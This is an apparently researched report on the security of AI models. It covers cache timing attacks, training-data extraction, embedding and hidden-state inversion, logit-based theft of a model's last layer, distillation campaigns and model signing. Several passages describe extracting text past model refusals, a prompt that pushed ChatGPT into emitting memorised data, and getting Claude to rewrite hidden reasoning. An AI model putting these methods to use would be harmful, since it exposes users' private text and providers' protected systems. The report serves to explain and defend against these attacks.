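Yan and Zhang propose delaying suspicious replies instead, so that a cached prompt looks as slow as a new one while the GPU moves on to other work. This may not be enough, because Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, showed that the saved time speeds up every request waiting behind the cached one. Their attacker sends short requests before and after a guessed prompt and watches when those finish, so the attack doesn't depend on how quickly the guessed prompt is answered. On a single server running at up to half its capacity, one attempt was almost always enough to tell whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache.

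Random delays had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply to make this attack unreliable. Delays at the upper end would cancel the speed that caching is meant to provide.

### Where TLS ends

A TLS connection protects a prompt only as far as the next computer that decrypts it. At a large provider, this is often a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers. It may encrypt the prompt again or send it over the internal network in readable form. If the user has an independent app that goes through a relay, the app's developer, the relay and the provider each decrypt the prompt and can store a copy.

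Copies of a chat can end up in the conversation history, records kept to detect abuse, and error reports. Disk encryption doesn't protect these copies from an employee or intruder who can use the logging system. Sun and Xiao report that providers also keep the contents of the prompt cache for about five minutes to 24 hours.

Deletion rules limit what a later breach can expose, though courts can override them. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept API prompts for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. That May, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve. Services built on confidential computing, such as Apple's, try to hide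 prompts from the operator, but an eavesdropper can still see the size and timing of the traffic unless the service disguises them.

Organisations that run their own models have to set up encryption themselves. Two popular programs for running models, vLLM and Ollama, use unencrypted HTTP by default. This does little harm if the model and the user are on the same computer. On an office network, anyone who can capture the traffic can read the prompts, unless the operator installs a certificate or puts a TLS server in front of the program. When vLLM spreads a model over several machines, the traffic between them is also unprotected by default, and its developers tell operators to keep those machines on an isolated network.

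## Does encrypting training data keep it secret once a model has learned from it?

Encryption keeps a stored dataset secret from people without the key, but a model trained on the decrypted text can repeat parts of it to anyone allowed to ask it questions. Most models can reproduce very little of most books, though a few can reproduce whole novels. Developers can put a mathematical limit on this leakage during training, but so far doing so has greatly reduced the model's quality.

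### What encryption does for a dataset

A developer can protect training data the same way as weights, with envelope encryption and strict access control. Google trained its Gemma 2 27B model on 13 trillion tokens, which is about 52 terabytes of text at four bytes per token. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured, one processor core could encrypt that much text in about an hour.

Training software must decrypt each batch of text before the model can learn from it. The model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Afterwards, the weights hold traces of the text that the dataset's AES key doesn't protect. If the developer destroys the key, the dataset becomes unreadable, but the model answers as before. Confidential computing can hide the text from the data centre's operator during training, but it doesn't change what the finished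 model can repeat.

Training also removes the dataset's access controls. A database can restrict a salary file to certain employees, but a model uses the same weights for everyone, and those weights don't record which document a sentence came from or who was allowed to read it.

### How researchers measure memorisation

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data. In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens from a training document, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The probability that it does so is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

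P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90 per cent, its chance of reproducing the whole passage is only 0.5 per cent. At 99 per cent per token, the chance is about 61 per cent. A model can therefore reproduce a long passage reliably only if it gives every correct token a probability close to 100 per cent, which rarely happens with text that was not in its training data.

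Short matches are much weaker evidence of memorisation, because a good model can often guess the end of an ordinary sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after training. With 10-token endings, the model completed 7.54 per cent of the training passages and about 1.84 per cent of the later ones, which it could not have memorised. Roughly a quarter of the apparent leakage was therefore good guessing. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

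### From a phone number to whole novels

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that an outsider could recover training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had the model generate a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 samples to which it assigned unusually high probability. More than 600 were exact copies of training text. One contained a person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number. Some of the recovered passages appeared in only one training document.

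In ordinary use, the 2023 version of ChatGPT produced memorised text about 50 times less often than earlier models. But in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a prompt that made it stop behaving like a chatbot and produce memorised text 150 times more often. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200. They confirmed the matches by searching nine terabytes of public web text, so their count would have missed any private training text in the output.

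*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of 200 books had been memorised by 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most models had memorised little of most books. On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled from a large collection of pirated books, but it had memorised nearly all of some books, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Starting from the opening few words of *Harry Potter*, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the entire 304-page book.

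Commercial chatbots have safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get 13 books out of four such models, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, their best runs gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the main run | Refused at first? |
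|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

Most of the other runs on copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less. The researchers adjusted the settings for each model separately, so the table doesn't rank the models by safety. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but a more persistent, chapter-by-chapter attempt recovered more. As a check, they also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and recovered nothing.

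All four companies have since released newer models, so the percentages are now mainly evidence of what was possible. A famous novel is unusually easy to extract because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web. A confidential letter that appears once in the training data is much less likely to be extracted, although the GPT-2 results show that it can be.

A model can also hold text that nobody could realistically extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have been trained on. They found that the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of the older novel, but only 12.3 per cent was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, even when they supplied the 50 tokens before each passage. Some memorised passages would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts to extract, which at a thousand attempts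 a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Models trained on data other than text are also affected. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) describes a similar attack on models trained on DNA sequences, and notes that researchers have also extracted training pictures from image generators.

### What makes a model memorise more

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more training text when they are larger, when a passage appears more often in the data, and when the prompt includes more of the text before the passage. Each relationship is roughly logarithmic, so every tenfold increase adds a similar amount.

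Longer prompts can extract much more of a memorised text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could extract passages covering about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. An attacker who already has part of a confidential document therefore has a much better chance of extracting the rest.

Models of similar size can memorise very different amounts of the same book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4 and 6 per cent. The developers' choices about data and training must account for much of the difference, though outsiders can't tell which choices.

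Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't always reduce how much of it a model reproduces. Nasr and colleagues tested two sizes of Pythia, an open research model that comes in versions trained with and without duplicates. The versions trained without duplicates produced slightly more memorised text.

### What output filters achieve

Providers also train models to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and some run a filter that compares each answer with protected text. Both measures stop many casual attempts to extract text. The filter needs a searchable copy of the text it protects, which gives the provider another sensitive database to secure.

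Exact matching is easy to defeat. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter to block exact copies of public code, but *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) showed that it let through copies with different capitals or spacing, sometimes when no one was trying to evade it. Tests that look only for exact copies also miss near-copies. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a model had no chance of reproducing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but an 86 per cent chance of reproducing it with at most five tokens changed.

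Refusals and filters do not remove memorised text from a model's weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that further training on an apparently harmless writing task could make a model reproduce passages that its safety training had suppressed. Someone who stole the weights could also run the model without the provider's filter.

### How differential privacy limits memorisation

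Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Suppose D is a dataset and D′ is the same dataset with one record removed. A training procedure M, which includes some random choices, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible finished models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. A small ε means the model would probably have turned out much the same without the record, so the model can't reveal much about that record. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions.

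For example, suppose someone suspects that a particular letter was in the training data and examines the model for evidence. Leaving δ aside, the evidence can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, however clever the method:

| ε | e^ε | A suspicion of 1% can rise to at most | A suspicion of 50% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
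| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually reveal much less. Still, a developer who advertises differential privacy with an ε of 8 guarantees very little.

To achieve the guarantee, the training software separately computes how each example would change the weights. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes, and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides any single example's contribution, but the model can still learn patterns that thousands of examples share.

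### VaultGemma and its cost

Google used this method throughout the training of VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of some 53 trillion tokens, or about four times the size of the dataset.

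The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. A long document may be spread over several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. If a secret appears in seven sequences, the standard calculation multiplies ε by seven, to 14. That value hardly limits the odds, which can rise by a factor of 1.2 million. To protect each person, a developer would have to group everything about that person into one unit, which is very difficult with text from the web.

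In practice, the model leaked less than this worst case allows. Sinha and colleagues gave it the beginnings of about a million training passages and detected no exact or approximate memorisation. Every earlier Gemma model they compared it with had memorised a detectable amount.

The loss of quality was large. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense predictions, it scored 39.1 against 61.0. The gap was smaller on a test of social reasoning, 46.2 against 49.3. Sinha and colleagues put its usefulness at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier. The especially poor trivia score makes sense, because the training method suppresses facts that appear in only a few documents much as it suppresses private details.

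A developer can instead apply differential privacy only when adapting an existing model to confidential records. This protects those records but not the data used in the original training. Many organisations could avoid the problem by keeping confidential documents out of training and letting the model look them up when a user asks. The search system can then check each user's permissions, but it also creates a new kind of sensitive data.

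### Recovering text from embeddings

Such systems usually search with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers for each text by default. The system stores an embedding for every passage, computes another for the user's question, and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Because an embedding looks meaningless to a person, a company might protect it less carefully than the document.

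An attacker can often turn an embedding back into text by guessing and correcting. *ctELM* (2026) describes one such method, Vec2Text, in which one model guesses the text from its embedding. The attacker computes the embedding of that guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to improve the wording. After enough rounds, the guess may match the original text exactly.

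Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried to recover texts of 60 to 80 characters from their embeddings, using 800 samples of each type of text. With text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related instructions and 24.5 per cent of general ones exactly, apart from capitals and spacing. They tested only short texts and one version of the attack, so the rates don't show how much of a page-long medical letter an attacker could recover. But an attacker may not need every word if they can recover the patient's name and diagnosis.

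According to the overview in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), the attacker needs either access to the same embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Attackers can usually get access because companies sell these models to the public. One recent method, Zero2Text, needs neither leaked pairs nor special training.

### Recovering a prompt from a model's internal numbers

At every layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, under common mathematical assumptions about how models are built and trained, two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. They also compared these hidden states for about 5 billion pairs of prompts on real models and found no matches.

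They then used this result to recover prompts. A hidden state depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so an attacker with the states for every position in one layer can work from left to right:

1. Run the model on each possible first token until its hidden state matches the first stolen one.
2. Keep that token, try each possible second token after it, and compare with the second stolen state.
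3. Continue in this way to the end of the prompt.

GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens. Recovering a prompt one token at a time takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million. The researchers reduced this further by ordering their guesses better, and they recovered all 100 of their test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each.

The attacker must be able to run the same model, which is easy if its weights are public. The proof implies that the last hidden state alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state to future work. They mention a leaked cache as one way an attacker might get the states. Providers' prompt caches are therefore as sensitive as the prompts.

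Data-protection law may not reflect this yet. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights are not personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument concerns training data. They want the rules for users' text to also apply to stored hidden states.

### What it costs to protect an embedding store

Embeddings and cached model states need the same protection as the text they came from, including the same access rules and deletion dates. Encrypting them on disk takes very little computing time. Embeddings for ten million passages, at 1,536 four-byte numbers each, take up about 61 gigabytes, which one processor core could encrypt with AES-GCM in under five seconds.

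AES hides which embeddings are similar, so a database has to decrypt them in memory to search them. Confidential computing makes it harder for an intruder to read them there, and it only slightly slowed the document search system that Chrapek and colleagues tested.

Homomorphic encryption would allow a search without decryption. To compare a question with one passage, the server multiplies the matching numbers in the lists that represent them and adds up the results. For ten million passages, that is about 15 billion multiplications. An ordinary database uses an index to skip most of them, but a server that can't read the results of its comparisons can't use them to choose which passages to skip. If a full search normally took one second, it would take nearly three hours at the 10,000-fold slowdown that Chrapek and colleagues give as an upper limit for language models.

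Two methods need less computation than encryption because they only alter the embeddings. A company could apply the same secret rotation to every embedding, which preserves their similarities and barely slows the search. But someone who obtained 1,536 suitable pairs of original and rotated embeddings could calculate the rotation with ordinary algebra. Adding random noise makes the text harder to recover, but *TextCrafter* (2025) describes a conflict between privacy and usefulness, because the altered embedding must stay close enough to the original for the search to work.

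## Can a model be copied through its own interface?

A customer can copy much of what a model does by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Working out the model's weights from those answers is far harder. Researchers have recovered one layer of commercial models this way, but nobody has published a method that recovers a whole large model.

### Why a model gives away more than a cipher

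AES and a language model both use secret numbers to turn an input into an output. A good cipher's outputs look random to anyone without the key, so an attacker can choose billions of inputs, see each one encrypted, and still be no closer to finding the key.

A model's answers carry information about its weights. They can't look random, because customers pay for what the weights have learned. A tiny model might have two secret weights, a and b, and answer any number x with ax + b. If it answers 0 with 4 and 1 with 7, then b is 4 and a is 3, and the attacker has copied the whole model with two queries. Researchers use the term "model extraction" for recovering a model's weights or structure from its answers.

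### How scores reveal the last layer

For each new token, a language model multiplies its final hidden state by a fixed matrix of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden state

Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary has many more entries than the hidden state has numbers. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, computes 32,000 scores from only 8,192 numbers, so the scores can't vary independently.

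Suppose a toy model has three hidden numbers and five tokens. Its matrix makes the first three scores equal to the three hidden numbers. The fourth score is the sum of the first two hidden numbers, and the fifth is the sum of the last two. Four prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 3, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 4, 0 | 1, 4, 0, 5, 4 |
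| C | 0, 2, 5 | 0, 2, 5, 2, 7 |
| D | 3, 3, −2 | 3, 3, −2, 6, 1 |

The scores for D equal A + B − C in every position. For the fourth token, that is 3 + 5 − 2 = 6. The scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of A, B and C. If the five scores could vary freely, the attacker would need five answers before all further ones were combinations of them. Here three are enough, so the hidden state must contain three numbers. This count is called the model's width, and it gives a rival a rough idea of the model's total size.

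The same answers reveal the matrix W, except for an unknown three-by-three matrix that mixes its columns. The scores for A, B and C, written side by side as columns, form a matrix Q = W × H, where H contains the three hidden states. The attacker knows Q but can't tell exactly how it divides into W and H.

### What researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) carried out this attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, rather than all the scores. It also let customers add a number of their choice, called a logit bias, to the scores of particular tokens.

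Together, these two features revealed the rest. The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside R, the token that normally came first. If y is a reported log-probability and z an original score, then for each of the four tokens i

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

The researchers repeated this with other groups of four to get every score relative to R. The scores contained small rounding errors, so they looked for the point where new answers added almost nothing beyond those errors.

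| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers recovered the full layer only for ada and babbage, and then deleted the data.

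OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but some developers use that feature to control the form of a model's answers. A milder restriction is to stop customers from using logit bias and seeing log-probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes an independent discovery of the same leak and argues that the leak does more good than harm. The pattern of scores works as a signature of the model, so customers can use it to check whether a provider has quietly changed the model they pay for.

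### Why a whole model is harder to recover

The last layer of LLaMA 65B contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the total. The earlier layers include steps that are not simple multiplications and additions, so an attacker can't recover those layers by counting independent answers. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond one layer.

The number of queries might be less of an obstacle than turning the answers into the weights of the earlier layers, which nobody knows how to do. The researchers' best method revealed four scores per query at about 23 bits each, or 11.5 bytes in all. If every bit contained something new about the weights, an attacker would need at least 170 billion queries to recover the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example. At the $20 per million queries they paid for their most expensive target, that would cost about $3.5 million,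 which a government or a large company could afford.

Two papers show that other kinds of hidden information can also be recovered. *What do your logits know?* (2026) shows that a model's 20 highest scores can reveal details of its input unrelated to the user's question. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to recover the reasoning that many models write before their final answer, which providers often hide or show only in summary. The method recovered reasoning from several commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some of it contained passwords and keys that users had typed.

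### How distillation copies behaviour

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. It doesn't reveal the teacher's weights. A developer who wants to copy a model's programming skill could proceed like this:

1. Collect or write a large number of programming tasks.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, with its reasoning if possible.
3. Discard answers that fail a test, such as code that doesn't run.
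4. Train the student to predict the remaining answers token by token.

The student has its own weights and may differ from the teacher in size and structure. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that "distillation" originally meant training the student to match the teacher's probabilities, a method published in 2015. Today it usually means training on the teacher's text alone. Hiding the scores therefore blocks extraction of the last layer but does little against distillation.

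Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported unauthorised distillation in February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time. It blamed such attempts on private companies and researchers around the world but named none.

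OpenAI made accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The memo described new methods of evading OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The News, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes a passage about DeepSeek employees who wrote code to collect the outputs of US models automatically. Neither report gives the number of accounts or exchanges.

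Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies of distillation attacks and attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June, it accused Alibaba in a letter to US senators and officials (The Next Web, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*). In September, it made further accusations in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

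| Date of accusation | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million, April to June | Nearly 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups |
| September | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
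| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Not given |
| September | Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | 273 in one ten-day period |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their totals can't simply be added. Not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

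Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. One forwarded request contained working login details for a Russian government database. TLS may have protected the request on each connection, but the customer didn't know that a third company would decrypt it.

Both companies also obtained hidden reasoning that Anthropic's service had not returned in readable form. They got Claude to write the reasoning out again in a new session, so they did not need to break any encryption.

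### Replies and doubts

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-owned Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the June letter.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), calling them a double standard without "any actual evidence" and saying that many US companies have distilled Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports one such case, in which the US company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its model Inkling. Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights, and Sequoia considers this use legal.

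In July US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee who joked that the company must have trained K3 in the 15 days between the two releases. The timing makes it implausible that Moonshot built K3 entirely from Fable 5's answers, but it could still have added some of them late in training or used answers from older Claude models.

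In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. At least one detail is doubtful, because the advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as unfounded, as Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

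Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's figures. The company says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports the US export controls that restrict their access to chips. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), SCSP, a US think tank that favours stronger protection, treats the figures as allegations. It adds that the gap between US and Chinese models is narrowing, but that this doesn't prove distillation is the cause.

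Researchers also disagree about how much distillation helps. Anthropic says it found large gains in its own tests from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from leading models are useful training data but argues that Chinese developers would not slow down much without them. The commentary site Interconnected expects only a temporary setback, mainly for the smaller independent companies.

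The largest campaign, Alibaba's, involved 151 million exchanges. If each produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 151 billion, or about 1 per cent of the 13 trillion tokens used to train Gemma 2 27B. That is far too little to replace ordinary training, but it could greatly improve particular skills such as programming.

### Controls on copying

An answer that helps an honest customer can also help train a competing model, so providers can only make distillation slower and more expensive.

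Account verification makes it harder to open thousands of accounts under false names. Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it suspects resale or access from an unsupported country. But many companies reach Claude through proxy services, which resell access and often use login details stolen from legitimate customers. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Honest users who trigger a check have to provide personal information, and those who can't complete the check lose access.

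Rate limits, which cap how much each account can use, would have done little against the campaign in Anthropic's June letter. The campaign made nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts. SCSP dates it from 22 April to 5 June, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which an ordinary user could easily reach. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, an average of at most about 860 each. A limit low enough to stop that might also interrupt a programmer whose AI agent works all day. The agencies' advisory recommends looking for more specific signs, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

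Providers can also look for patterns across accounts. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations of it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest distillation. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign this way before MiniMax released the model it was training. Providers have to analyse customers' requests to find such patterns, which is difficult if they have promised to store nothing. A hospital that sends the same instructions with thousands of medical letters might also look suspicious.

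Showing less of a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful for training another model. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and with Fable 5.1 Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that precede that reasoning. These limits also make it harder for honest users to check how the model reached an answer, and they give developers less freedom to edit long conversations.

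The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and Google says it has defences that can make a student model perform worse. This could harm an honest customer more than a ban would, because a customer who is wrongly suspected may rely on a worse answer without knowing it. According to the advisory, Chinese companies already test answers for signs of such countermeasures.

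Contract terms give a provider grounds to close an account or sue, but they don't physically prevent copying. Other laws may offer little help. Some of the experts Shen cites argue that a model's output has no copyright protection, and a former US export-control official told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API does not count as exporting it. Sequoia says that the terms bar Western companies from using answers from GPT or Claude to train competing models, so some learn from Chinese models instead. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that the best downloadable models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, which reduces the need for closed ones.

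A company can also obtain a model's answers without opening an account. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had collected them through apps and resellers. Account checks and rate limits don't affect this kind of buyer, because it never contacts the provider.

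## What can signatures and hashes prove about a model or its training data?

A signature can prove who issued a model and that nobody has changed its files since. A hash can show that a piece of training data hasn't changed since someone first recorded it. Neither shows that the model behaves well. If an attacker corrupts the training data and the developer doesn't notice, they will sign the corrupted model and the signature will be valid.

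### Signing a list of hashes

A large model consists of many files. They include the weights, the settings and the table that the software uses to cut text into tokens. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine an old file with newer ones and every signature would still be valid. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends one signature for the whole collection:

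1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file. It can work on many files at once and divide very large ones into portions.
2. It writes the hashes into a list, called a manifest, in a fixed format.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key and stores the signature in a separate file.
4. The user's software checks the signature and whether it comes from a developer the user trusts.
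5. It computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differs, it refuses to load the model.

Suppose the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example is stored as 400 files of 5 gigabytes each. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes per file, so the hashes take up 12.8 kilobytes in total. Changing a single weight changes the hash of its file, so it no longer matches the original.

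The user should run the check immediately before loading the model, because an intruder could alter the files after an earlier check. Step 4 matters just as much, since anyone can create a key and use it to sign a harmful model.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) turned this procedure into a standard in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that it works with any model format and several kinds of key. Signers can use their own long-term key, though they must replace it if it relies on a weakened elliptic curve. They can also use Sigstore, a free service that checks the signer's identity through an existing account, such as email, and issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The signer then discards the private key so that nobody can steal it later.

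A flaw in Sigstore undermined this design until November 2026. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that Sigstore accepted a public key equivalent to zero for a signature method called Ed25519. To check such a signature, which consists of a point R and a number s, software tests whether

s × B = R + h × A

Here A is the public key, B is a fixed point on the curve, and h is a number computed partly from the message. If A is zero, h × A is zero for every message, so the same signature is valid for all of them. A weakness in how Sigstore handled timestamps also let an expired certificate keep working. Someone who stole one login credential could therefore sign new files in the victim's name indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw on the day Chainguard reported it. The OpenSSF tool uses Sigstore's Python library, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. That library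 was among those fixed, so anyone who checks models with the tool should use an up-to-date version of the library.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with automatic signing during uploads to Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that developers often sign only the weights, and that signatures covering a whole release are rare on open sites. When only the weights are signed, an attacker can change other files, such as the chat template, which sets the text that a program puts around each prompt.

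### The copy people actually run

Many people who run a model on their own computer use a compressed version with about 4 bits per weight. Usually a third party makes it, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it because every file has changed. The third party can sign the new files, but that only proves who compressed the model, not that they started from the developer's weights or that they added nothing.

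Someone else could verify this by repeating the compression and checking that the result is identical. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. Liu and Tsai tried to repeat it for four repositories but could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe, seven of the eight target files matched bit for bit, so better records would solve much of the problem.

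### Files that run code when opened

Loading some model files can let an attacker take over the computer before the model produces any output. The best-known such format is pickle, the Python programming language's built-in way of saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and one type of instruction can call almost any Python function. This might be a harmless function that arranges numbers in a table, but a malicious file can call the function that runs operating-system commands and use it to steal passwords.

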